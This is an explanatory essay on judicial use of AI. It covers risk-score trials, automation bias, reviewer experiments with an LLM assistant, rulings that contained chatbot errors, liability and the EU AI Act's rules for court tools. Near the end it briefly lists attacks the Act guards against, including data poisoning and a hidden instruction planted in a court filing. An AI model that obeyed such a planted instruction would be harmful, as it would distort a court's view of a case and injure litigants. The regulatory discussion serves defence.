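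A later trial covered four Utah counties, where judges make the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from that trial. The table shows how often judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendations in each trial. The Utah totals are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Trial | Agreement when judges did not see the score | Agreement when they saw it | Typical disagreement |
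|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | 69.9% | 75.5% | Judge more lenient than the tool |
| Utah | 42.3% | 48.3% | Judge harsher than the tool |

The Utah judges were much tougher. When the tool recommended release without bail, they required cash bail in about 80% of cases if they had not seen the recommendation, and in about 72% if they had. But seeing the score raised judges' agreement with the tool by about six percentage points in both places.

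The column for judges who did not see the score provides a comparison that courts usually lack. In Dane County, judges agreed with the tool in 70% of cases without seeing the score, and seeing it changed the overall rate of agreement by about one case in eighteen. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges who saw the score followed it, but that figure matches the group who did not see it.

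Trials may also understate a score's effect, because a judge who sees the score in half her cases may begin to apply its logic to the rest. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County data to examine how judges' behaviour can shift such estimates. Non-randomised studies give a more favourable picture. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 of them in which the odds of incarceration fell by 37% after courts adopted risk tools. They call this a small reduction, though it would take a court from jailing 50% of defendants to jailing 39%. A better reason to doubt the result than its size is that more than half of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias.

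### Automation bias

Judges who followed a score blindly would show automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that people using automated systems can act on wrong advice or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. Some miss the signs of an error, and others assume that the system is more likely to be right than they are. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether the person has to answer for the result.

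Whether researchers find automation bias also depends on whom they test. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In many of the nine, the participants were online workers paid to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a stranger would reoffend. All four of the others tested experts on tasks from their own work. An online worker who earns more by finishing quickly has little reason to check the algorithm's advice, so such experiments probably overstate automation bias among judges.

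Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign so far that judges over-rely on risk scores, and they point to Virginia, where the scores' influence shrank over time. This is good evidence about scores but much weaker evidence about language models, because a judge can consider a single number alongside everything else she knows about the defendant, while a language model's summary can affect how she reads the whole file, as in the tile case.

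### Reviewing the work of a language model

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested law-trained reviewers on a task much closer to the payment orders described earlier. If a person is sued over a debt and does not respond, a court in Los Angeles can give judgment to the creditor after checking the papers. Its staff have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 judgments the court had granted. The court should have refused judgment in 4% of these cases and reduced the amount in 10%, and in 32% the creditor should have corrected the papers first.

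They then built an assistant on GPT-4.1, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed. For each requirement, the assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cites passages from the file. Software checks that each quotation appears in the documents before the model writes its explanation, and the reviewer can open the original page. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed up to 12 cases each, half with the assistant and half without.

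 Students with the assistant were right about 5.3 percentage points more often on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time.

Students who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes. They also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without it got right, but its correct advice helped more than its wrong advice hurt. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone, although the differences were not statistically significant. This still contrasts with a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, in which people who saw a risk score predicted better than people who did not, but worse than the score itself.

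The likely reason is that the students could check the advice. A reviewer can open a cited page and see in seconds whether it gives the date of the last payment, but nobody can look up whether a defendant will reoffend. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations of an AI's reasoning made people rely more on its wrong answers, while explanations that helped them verify the answer reduced over-reliance. They also describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) with 206 law students. AI highlighting in legal complaints cut the time students needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. These findings favour court tools that direct judges to the original document over tools that replace it.

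The experiment has several limits as a test of judicial control. The participants were students, they had ten minutes per case instead of four, and they worked from an explicit checklist. Serious defects were rare, so some of the results rest on one or two cases. The researchers also planted no mistakes beyond those the assistant made itself, so the experiment cannot show how reviewers would handle a convincing false quotation or a deliberately distorted summary.

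Omissions are an even harder problem. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, distinguishes errors that appear in an output, such as an invented case, from facts or authorities that are missing from it. A reviewer can look up an error that appears in the text, but she has to redo the work to find an omission, because nothing in the text shows what is missing. The checklist in Los Angeles reduced this problem by fixing in advance what the assistant had to look for. The judge in the tile case had no such list, and she could have verified every sentence of her summary without learning that the builder had written a letter.

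### When overriding makes things worse

Overriding a tool more often can increase errors, even though a high override rate might reassure a court worried about automation bias. Suppose a tool gives a yes-or-no answer in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them. A judge who wants to show her independence overrides 100 answers at random. On average, she corrects 10 wrong answers and reverses 90 right ones, which raises the number of errors from 100 to 180.

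If the judge overrides the algorithm n times and a share h of those overrides correct a wrong answer, the number of errors changes from 100 to 100 + n(1 − 2h). Overriding therefore reduces errors only when more than half of the overrides correct a wrong answer.

| Overrides | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers reversed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 at random | 10 | 90 | 180 |
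| 100, well chosen | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 20, very well chosen | 18 | 2 | 84 |

The judge in the last row overrides the tool in only 2% of cases and looks passive, but she does almost as well as the judge who overrides it five times as often. The calculation gives all errors equal weight, but a judge who thinks jailing a harmless person is much worse than releasing a dangerous one could reasonably accept more errors in total to jail fewer harmless people.

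Real judges override algorithmic recommendations selectively, but some choose the wrong ones to override. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Angelova and colleagues on 62 judges, a minority of whom made better decisions than the algorithm recommended.

Both groups of judges used information beyond the score, but only the better judges used it well. They were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

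An override rate reveals little by itself, as Harris County, Texas, shows. According to *Judging Risk*, a federal judge found that the county's judges had departed from pretrial staff's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) later analysed 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates there. In similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. If judges differ that much, many of their departures from any recommendation will depend on which judge hears the case.

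The same study also gives examples of useful overrides. For each magistrate, Manchanda and colleagues identified the decisions that no good simple model of that magistrate could reproduce, then read the records for a sample of them. Every decision in the sample involved something that a tool using the same data would have missed: a data-entry or form error, charges from outside the county that weren't in the data, or a particular detail that the magistrate had mentioned.

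Judges may also reject a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how criminal court judges' concerns about legitimacy affect their use of pretrial scores. A score that misrepresents a defendant's risk can damage the standing of the judge who relies on it.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, co-author of the 2019 experiment, drew on findings like these to criticize rules that require human oversight. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Green argues that the policies do harm because the presence of a human makes a faulty tool look acceptable, and because they let the agency that chose the tool and the company that sold it shift the blame to the official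 who used it. He would require an agency to show, before using a tool, that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit that case to public review.

Green's claim about human ability is too strong if it covers all court work. The students in Los Angeles caught most of the assistant's errors, and the Dane County judges outperformed the tool they were free to ignore. Virginia's judges spared young defendants much of the extra punishment that the scores would have brought. Defenders of human review can also argue that somebody has to be able to correct wrong or missing data, as in Harris County. But these results come from particular tools and tasks, so they support Green's demand that a court test its oversight before relying on it.

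Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, studied the rules and guidance on AI for the state's lawyers and courts. The documents call for error rates and lists of unsuitable uses, but neither exists, so they rely on training, checklists and careful review instead. When the court system approves a product, it certifies that the technology is safe to use, but not that the product suits a particular task. Judges must validate the output themselves, and at least one has improvised reliability tests in the middle of a dispute. A court can follow the rules and guidance without anyone knowing whether the review catches errors.

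A practical answer to Green is that courts without AI make errors too. Worledge and colleagues randomly sampled 92 requests for default judgment in Los Angeles. The court had granted all of them, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. If the court had to wait for full proof that an assistant works, such errors would continue. This is a good argument for carefully measured trials, but it does not justify putting a tool into general use just because a rule requires someone to review its output.

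### Loss of skill

Oversight that works today could weaken if judges stop practising the skills it requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that automation bias undermines competence by discouraging active reasoning and verification. The judges' council had the same worry. A judge who has read summaries for ten years may be slower to notice that a summary left out a letter in the file, and new judges may never learn to check for such omissions.

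Risk scores seem unlikely to weaken judges' skills much, since judges in Kentucky and Virginia relied on them less over time. Summaries and drafts are a greater concern, because they take over the reading and writing through which judges learn a case. The studies here mostly measured decisions made with a tool, and did not test whether judges had become worse at deciding without one. A court could test this by repeating the Dane County design over several years, withholding the tool in a random share of cases and checking whether the quality of unaided decisions declined. Those cases would also keep judges in practice.

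### What a court would have to measure

Williams measures appropriate reliance on a tool by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. In the example above, the judge who overrides at random accepts 90% of the correct answers and catches 10% of the wrong ones. A judge who accepts everything gets all of the correct answers but catches none of the wrong ones. A court needs both rates for each tool and task, because a judge who reliably spots a wrong date may still miss a misquoted precedent.

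To calculate them, the court must know which outputs were wrong. Worledge and colleagues had three trained people assess each file independently and took the majority view as the correct answer. For summaries, the assessors would have to read the whole file without seeing the summary, or they would miss the same omissions as the judge. This method works less well for questions on which competent judges disagree, such as what sentence to impose. On those questions, the court can check the facts and authorities behind a decision, but it cannot mark the decision itself right or wrong.

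When a tool rarely makes errors, it is hard to measure how often judges catch them. Suppose a tool is wrong in 4% of cases and judges catch 80% of its errors. An audit of 500 cases would contain about 20 errors, so the estimated catch rate would have a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points either way. To narrow that to five points, the court would need about 246 errors, or about 6,150 cases. More accurate tools make the rate even harder to measure, because judges see fewer errors and auditors have fewer to count.

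A court could get around this by planting errors in copies of closed files and asking judges to review them under their normal time limits. It could choose the type and severity of each error, including omissions, without putting any litigant at risk. Judges who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual, so the result would be closer to an upper limit than to their usual performance. The court would therefore also need to record how long judges spend on real files and whether they open the original documents. These records could easily be used to monitor individual judges, so court managers should see only the combined figures.

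## Who answers when an algorithmic system contributes to a wrong decision

Even a court that tests its review will let some errors through. Suppose the judge in the tile case signs the draft, and the builder has to pay in full for tiles that arrived half broken. The builder may want a corrected judgment, an explanation, a sanction for whoever was careless, or compensation. He has to ask different people for each, and some of those people owe him nothing directly.

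| Who | What the builder can seek | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Reasons, a corrected judgment, discipline for misconduct | Immunity from damages claims; limits on discipline for the content of rulings |
| Clerk or registrar | Internal discipline; a judge's review of a registrar's own decision | The judge's signature hides who prepared the text |
| Court administration | An account of why it approved the tool; repair of faulty software | Approval may cover security only; the builder may not know which tool the court used |
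| Supplier | Repair, technical records, money | The builder has no contract with the supplier; liability caps; trade secrets |
| State | Compensation | High thresholds for judicial error |

### The judge who signs

Under CEPEJ's guidelines, judges keep "ultimate and exclusive responsibility" for their decisions, whatever technology they used. An appeal court can therefore correct the result without settling whether the judge or a model made the mistake. The AI Incident Database (2025) describes a case in Esquel, Argentina, where a judge allegedly used ChatGPT in a criminal judgment in June 2025. The text still contained a line of chatbot output introducing a passage as ready to copy and paste. The appeal judges annulled the conviction in October.

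Compensation from the judge personally is much harder to get. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter, without a hearing or a lawyer for the girl. The US Supreme Court held that the daughter could not sue him for damages. American judges have this immunity for judicial acts, even grossly mistaken ones, unless they clearly had no jurisdiction. It would clearly cover careless use of a chatbot. The immunity is meant to let judges decide freely, without expecting the losing side to sue them.

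Judges can face discipline, but judicial independence limits it too, as a 2026 case from the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais shows. A trial court had convicted a 35-year-old man of raping a 12-year-old girl he lived with. O Popular's *MP recorre de absolvição de réu por estupro de adolescente* reports that he was sentenced to nine years and four months, as was the girl's mother, who had allowed them to live together. The state's appeal court acquitted both. According to *A extensão do conceito de vulnerável no crime de estupro* (2026), the vote was two to one. The majority accepted that the man and the girl had formed a family, although Brazilian law treats sex with a child under 14 as rape regardless of consent or any relationship.

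The published opinion also contained a prompt to ChatGPT. OECD's *AI Use in Judicial Decision Leads to Acquittal in Child Rape Case*, itself an AI-generated summary of press coverage, describes the prompt as a request to rewrite parts of the decision and links the tool directly to the acquittal. The summary reports no explanation from Magid Nauef Láuar, the judge who wrote the opinion. That link is doubtful, because a judge can decide a case first and then ask for help with the wording. The prompt is better evidence that nobody read the final text carefully, and it also raises a question about putting material from a confidential case into a commercial chatbot.

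Prosecutors appealed, and Láuar, acting alone, reversed the acquittal. Particle News' *Minas Gerais appeals court reinstates conviction for rape of 12 year old* reports that the appeal needed a collective decision, so a panel annulled his order and restored the man's conviction itself.

In its disciplinary complaint, *Pedido de Providências*, the Advocacia-Geral da União, the federal government's legal office, accepted that Brazilian judges normally cannot be disciplined for the content of a ruling. But it asked for an inquiry into the chamber's judges under an exception for "teratology", meaning a decision so aberrant that no legitimate reading of the law supports it. As a precedent, it cited the case of a judge censured for issuing permits for child labour.

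The National Council of Justice's inquiry began with the ruling and then widened to allegations that Láuar had committed sexual crimes (CNJ, 2026). Terra's *CNJ aprova abertura de processo contra desembargador que absolveu acusado de estupro* (2026) reports seven accusers. Láuar had been off the bench since February, and on 9 June the council voted unanimously to open formal proceedings and keep him suspended. The council could have pursued both lines of inquiry even if he had written the whole ruling himself.

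In Brazil, the council's regulation of February 2025 already left the judge fully responsible for drafts written with AI, according to Itabira Online. Yet Pedrosa (2026) reports in *Despacho em SC usa IA com comandos antes de decisão judicial* that in September another Brazilian court, in Santa Catarina, published an order with its AI instructions still attached.

Disciplinary bodies could avoid much of the conflict with judicial independence by examining how a judge worked instead of how he ruled. They can ask whether he read the authorities he cited, or disclosed confidential papers to a chatbot, without deciding whether he interpreted the law correctly. Portugal's judicial council opened such a case against judges of the Lisbon Court of Appeal who had allegedly used ChatGPT for a ruling that cited invented laws and precedents, according to OECD's *Portuguese Judge Disciplined for Using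 AI to Draft Court Ruling* (2025).

### When staff prepare the text

Judges relied on assistants' drafts long before chatbots, so the person who used an AI tool is often not the judge who signed the ruling. In 2023 the CNJ summoned Jefferson Rodrigues, a federal judge in the state of Acre, over a ruling that attributed non-existent precedents to a higher court. He said a "trusted advisor" had written the ruling with the help of AI, according to ABS-CBN's *Brazil judge under probe for AI errors in ruling*.

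Two American federal judges gave similar explanations in 2025. On 30 June, Julien Neals in New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A defence lawyer later pointed out that his opinion attributed quotations to cases that did not contain them and misstated the outcomes of some of the cases it cited. Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the lawyer reported the errors.

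Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued an order on 20 July that temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. The order named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the statute. Wingate replaced it and removed the original from the public docket. When the state's lawyers asked for an explanation, he attributed the mistakes to clerical error and declined to say more.

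Both judges gave a fuller account in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them. Neals said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, against his chambers' policy and the school's. Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from information on the docket. Both said the text had been released before the usual checks.

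Neals has since put in writing his oral ban on generative AI for research and drafting. Wingate now requires a second clerk to check every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached.

These are reasonable fixes, and Wingate's is stronger because a false citation is hard to miss when someone has to print the case. But the explanations describe an assistant who used a tool badly and a court that then issued a text the judge had not properly reviewed. A ban on chatbots addresses only the first failure.

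The explanations were also given in an unsatisfactory way. The parties most affected by Wingate's order asked him what had happened and received almost no explanation, while a senator received a detailed letter. Because legislators control court budgets, a judiciary that cares about its independence should prefer to explain such errors directly to the parties.

The parties have little recourse against the assistant. American courts generally extend judicial immunity to law clerks who help with judicial work, and their employer handles discipline. If a registrar decides something in her own name, however, a party can ask a judge to review the decision.

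### The administration that approved the tool and the company that supplied it

A faulty tool can repeat the same mistake across thousands of files. In December 2015, the Ministry of Justice for England and Wales learned that the calculator in its online form for divorce finances did not subtract debts when it worked out a person's net assets. The ministry found the fault in 3,638 forms, including 2,235 from closed cases. It wrote to the people affected, who could ask a court to reopen their settlements.

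No judge had chosen that calculator, and a judge reading one form had little reason to redo the sum. The ministry could find every affected case and warn people, which no individual judge could have done. A court administration should therefore owe the parties at least an account of the fault, a list of affected cases and an easy way to reopen them. In this case, however, the divorced couples still had to apply to reopen their cases, and some had settled years earlier.

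Approving a tool does not always mean vouching that it works, and New York's approval covers only a product's safety. But Williams notes that the state's interim policy classifies general-purpose chatbots as unsuitable for legal research and writing because they may invent citations. A judge or clerk there who uses one for research has departed from a specific instruction, which is easier for a supervisor to enforce than a general duty of care.

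Suppliers answer mainly to the court that buys from them. CEPEJ wants contracts to specify who is liable for data breaches and system failures, and wants courts to have the right to verify algorithms and training data. Popotas (2026), in *AI and Judicial Independence*, argues that suppliers should also be liable for defects that lead to miscarriages of justice.

The builder would still face two obstacles. He is not a party to the contract, which may also cap what the supplier owes. The supplier can also reply that the judge had a duty to open the file and find the builder's letter. The rule that makes the judge solely responsible for the decision gives the supplier a defence, even if the software's design made the omission likely.

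The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, removes part of this difficulty. It treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation without proving negligence. But it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes purely financial loss, so it would not help the builder recover the price of the tiles. Someone who became ill after a wrongful detention might have a claim if they could prove that the software caused the illness.

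### Contesting a score with a secret formula

Eric Loomis faced the problem of trade secrets in a criminal case. He pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also connected him to a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the assessment when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

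Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, kept secret how the tool weighted its factors. Loomis argued that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. He also objected to a sentence based on group statistics and to the tool's use of gender.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three of Loomis's arguments. He could check his questionnaire answers and the public records that went into the score, and the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court held that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. It also required reports with COMPAS scores to carry warnings, including that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies had raised concerns about how the tool classifies minority offenders.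 The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The right to check the inputs is useful but narrow. It let Loomis check each x in the scoring formula described earlier, but not the weights b or the cut-off for "high risk". If a wrong weight had pushed him into the top band, he could not have found out. The warnings do not solve this either, because they advise caution without specifying how far a judge should discount the score.

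Later decisions and laws have given people more access. In *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas appeal court held that a defendant was entitled to see the whole risk assessment used to set his probation conditions. A 2019 Idaho statute on pretrial tools went furthest. It opens the data and records behind a tool to public inspection, gives defendants the calculations for their own scores, and bars developers from using trade secrecy to block disclosure in a criminal case. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered access to the source code of DNA-analysis software, under a protective order that kept it confidential.

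The EU Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

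The Idaho statute, *Pickett* and the EU's general data protection law undermine the assumption that a court must choose between publishing a company's formula and denying the defendant any way to test it, but none of them overturns *Loomis*. The Idaho statute covers only pretrial tools, *Pickett* concerned evidence at trial, and the EU law does not govern criminal sentencing.

### Whether judges should disclose their use of AI

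Loomis knew about the score, but a party who doesn't know that a judge used AI cannot ask what it contributed to the decision. The rules on telling parties about AI use differ sharply.

CEPEJ gives parties the right to know which parts of a decision AI assisted with, and wants courts to document any use of AI in decision-making. The October 2025 guidance for England and Wales, announced in Judiciary of England and Wales' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), covers judges, clerks and other support staff. Under it, judges are personally responsible for what they sign but have no general obligation to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment.

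New York's interim policy relies on approved tools, compulsory training and checking by the user, rather than notice to the parties. The US federal judiciary falls between these positions. Its interim guidance was issued on 31 July 2025, days after Neals and Wingate withdrew their rulings, and warns against delegating core judicial functions to AI. It holds both users and those who approve the use of AI accountable, and asks them to consider whether to disclose that use. It also encourages each court to write its own policy, so litigants in neighbouring courts may face different practices.

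The case for disclosure is that a right to appeal means little if the party doesn't know what to challenge. Popotas argues that defendants cannot contest a tool if nobody revealed its use, and suggests that judges should at least disclose tools outside the officially approved set. This would cover the riskiest use without requiring a notice every time a judge uses the court's search engine. Its weakness is that judges who break the rules by using a private chatbot are the least likely to disclose it.

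Opponents of a disclosure requirement answer that judges have never had to disclose which clerk wrote a first draft or which textbook they consulted. The parties are entitled to the judge's reasons and can challenge them regardless of who or what drafted them. Disclosure could also prompt appeals about the tool instead of the merits. And since some people regard AI-assisted decisions as less legitimate, disclosure would put honest judges at a disadvantage to secretive ones. This may partly explain why so few Brazilian judges systematically disclose their use of AI.

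The comparison with clerks is a good argument against a duty to disclose spelling corrections. It is a weaker argument against disclosing summaries of evidence, because a judge knows her clerk, can question him about what he left out, and can hold him to account. Disclosure can be brief and specific. In *Evans v HMRC* (2025), Christopher McNall, a tax judge in England, explained that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the documents and had checked the result. He added that the application was procedural, was decided on paper, and did not require him to assess anyone's honesty.

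In the tile case, a note at the end of the judgment that the judge "used AI" would not help the builder much. If the court had sent both sides the summary before judgment, he would probably have noticed within minutes that his letter was missing. CEPEJ calls for all parties to have equal access to AI-generated outputs, which supports sharing the summary. Sharing takes more time than adding a notice, and it would not suit a judge's private notes on how she is inclined to rule. But when the material describes the parties' own evidence, they are best placed to spot an omission.

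### State liability and joint liability

Paragraph 76 of CEPEJ's guidelines would make the State answerable whenever a judicial error or a faulty generative AI system harms someone. The State could not excuse itself by arguing that the system acted autonomously or was too complex to understand. The injured person would not have to work out whether a judge, technician or supplier caused the harm before suing.

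But the same paragraph ties this responsibility to "existing principles of governmental liability", which often make it hard to win compensation for a judge's error. The EU Court of Justice held in *Köbler* (2003) that a State must compensate people when a court of last instance manifestly breaches EU law. Gerhard Köbler, an Austrian professor who had sought a pay supplement, still lost because the Austrian court's error was not manifest enough. That test would not apply to the builder, because his claim concerns an ordinary sale and he can still appeal. So although CEPEJ's position removes an excuse governments could use, it does not necessarily give the builder a new claim.

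A legislature could give a litigant a remedy by treating software failure separately from judicial error. If a court's system drops a letter from the file, the State could refund the litigant's costs without a trial about the judge's reasoning. The distinction is harder to draw once the judge has adopted a faulty summary from the system, because the software and the judge have then both contributed to the result.

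Popotas raises the possibility of joint liability for judges and the technicians who run courtroom AI. Technicians may make choices that shape the result, such as which documents a system reads, but only the judge signs the decision. Shared liability would give technicians a reason to take care and would avoid blaming a judge for a fault she could not see.

Popotas also sets out the main objection, that the threat of liability could pressure judges to follow AI recommendations. He lists liability regimes for judges who use AI among the ways of exerting undue influence over courts. A judge who makes a wrong decision can blame an approved tool if she followed it, but not if she overrode it. Agreeing with the tool would therefore be safer for her, which would defeat the purpose of the rules on human control. Technicians would face pressure too, and Popotas thinks they need as much protection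 from interference as judges do.

Under Italian law, someone harmed by a judge's serious fault generally seeks compensation from the State, not the judge. The State must then recover money from a judge who acted intentionally or with inexcusable negligence, though for negligence the law caps the amount at half a year's net salary. A similar scheme for court software could let the State recover from the supplier for a defect and from an official only for serious fault, such as publishing a draft without reading it. The definition of fault would have to exclude mere disagreement with a tool, or officials would again feel pressure to agree with it. The State could pursue the right person only if the court had kept an audit log of who used the tool and what it produced.

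## How the controls are written in the EU AI Act and in Brazil's Resolution 615

Two legal texts require audit logs like that and also impose duties on human oversight, security and error reports. The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers AI products of every kind and has a single entry for courts. Most of its duties fall on the company that builds a system. Resolution 615, which Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) approved in February 2025, covers only courts and puts nearly all the duties on them.

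### When the AI Act starts to bind courts

The Act's duties on high-risk court systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the date to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisors were behind schedule. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once the standards were available, but legislators preferred fixed dates. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* that these dates apply whether or not the standards are ready.

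If a court starts using a product before December 2027, the duties apply only once the product's design changes significantly, or from 2 August 2030 at the latest. The same delay covers further copies of an unchanged product, so a second court could install it in 2029 and still have until August 2030. This gives courts a reason to buy early, although suppliers update language-model products so often that few will stay unchanged for long.

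Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, requires providers and deployers to support their staff's AI literacy. The July amendment makes clear that they need not guarantee "any specific level" of it.

### Which court tools are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 8(a) covers systems meant to help a judicial authority with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and with applying the law to a concrete set of facts. The European Commission has published examples for courts, and it treats either kind of help as enough to make a system high-risk. It justifies this classification by the effect such systems can have on the rule of law, individual freedoms and the right to a fair trial.

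A tool that drafts judgments does both, as does one that drafts payment orders for undisputed debts. The Commission allows no exemption for the payment-order tool because its output is so close to the decision. A tool that selects precedents by analysing the facts of a case is high-risk, but a database that a judge searches by keyword is not. When a product combines several functions, the Commission assesses them together, so a supplier can't avoid the high-risk classification by describing each module as harmless.

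Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems, including those that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, or prepare for an assessment. The provider must document why it relies on an exemption and register the system. Software that sorts new claims by type can qualify, but loses the exemption if it also recommends whether a claim is admissible. Transcription, anonymisation, fee checks and website chatbots mostly fall outside point 8(a).

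Some of these distinctions are hard to defend. The Commission treats a tool that builds a chronology from the evidence as merely organising it, because the tool draws no conclusions. But the tool still selects which events to include. In the tile case, a chronology that left out the builder's letter would have misled the judge as badly as the summary did, and the Act would have required no log, accuracy figure or oversight for it.

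The Commission also exempts a tool that compares a finished draft with the file and lists factual points the draft leaves out. Judge Opperman's warning against AI as the "verifier of last instance" is a reason against this exemption, at least if judges treat an empty list as proof that nothing is missing. But such a tool could also catch the omissions that human reviewers find hardest to see.

The Commission classes case allocation by specialism, workload or holidays as an ancillary activity. The Act's protection against tampering therefore does not cover the system that decides which judge hears a case, and courts must rely on national law for it. The Act does not cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, because they do not meet its definition of AI. This would exclude a calculator like the one that miscounted assets in English divorces.

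These classifications are not final, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and only the EU Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

A supplier cannot avoid the high-risk label because a judge reads every draft. *Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen*, on the Swiss site datenrecht.ch, summarises the Commission's reasoning that since the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, oversight cannot also be a reason to exclude a system from that class.

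The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk according to the use its provider intends, so a company that sells a chatbot for ordinary office work has not built a high-risk system. A court that uses the chatbot to draft judgments changes its purpose and can become the provider under Article 25, with all of a provider's duties. The original company must then supply documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. In that case, the court could have to document a model that another company trained and will not explain.

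### What the system must be able to do

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. But the Act sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those records must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified it.

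Article 12 does not list specific items that court tools must log. A log showing that the software produced a draft at 10:42 might satisfy the article without showing whether the judge opened the file before signing. The paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough to comply, because many serious failures arise in how people delegate to a system and oversee it. The argument is convincing given the purpose of Article 12, but the wording of Article 12 does not clearly require such detail.

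Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider must design the system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The fourth item turns a freedom that CEPEJ only recommends into a legal requirement for the product. But neither Article 14 nor the article on deployers mentions the judge. A court could appoint one registrar to oversee a drafting tool for the whole court, and the judges who sign the drafts might not count as overseers. A recital adds that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity", but a recital explains the law and creates no duty by itself.

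Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The provider chooses the metrics and must declare them, along with the level of accuracy, in the instructions for use. Suppose a summary correctly states 25 of the 40 facts in a file that matter to an appeal. Its accuracy is 100% if measured by the statements in the summary, but 62.5% if measured by the relevant facts in the file. A provider that declares only the first figure does not tell the court how much the summary omits. The Commission's only task on accuracy metrics is to encourage the development of benchmarks, as appropriate.

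The same article contains the Act's version of the rule against outside interference. High-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must guard against several kinds of attack:

- data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data
- model poisoning, in which someone corrupts a ready-made component used in training
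- adversarial examples, meaning inputs designed to make the model err, which would probably include a hidden instruction in a filing
- attacks on confidentiality.

A court president who has a technician adjust the settings exploits authorised access, and probably neither of them counts as a "third party". Article 12 might help close this gap if the logs capture changes to the settings.

### What the court must do

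Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, which here is usually the court or its administration. The court must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and, to the extent that it controls the inputs, make sure they are relevant and representative. It may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database.

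The court must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. This gives litigants in the EU a clearer right to notice than the English or American guidance does. However, the right covers only natural persons, not companies, and does not entitle anyone to see the system's output.

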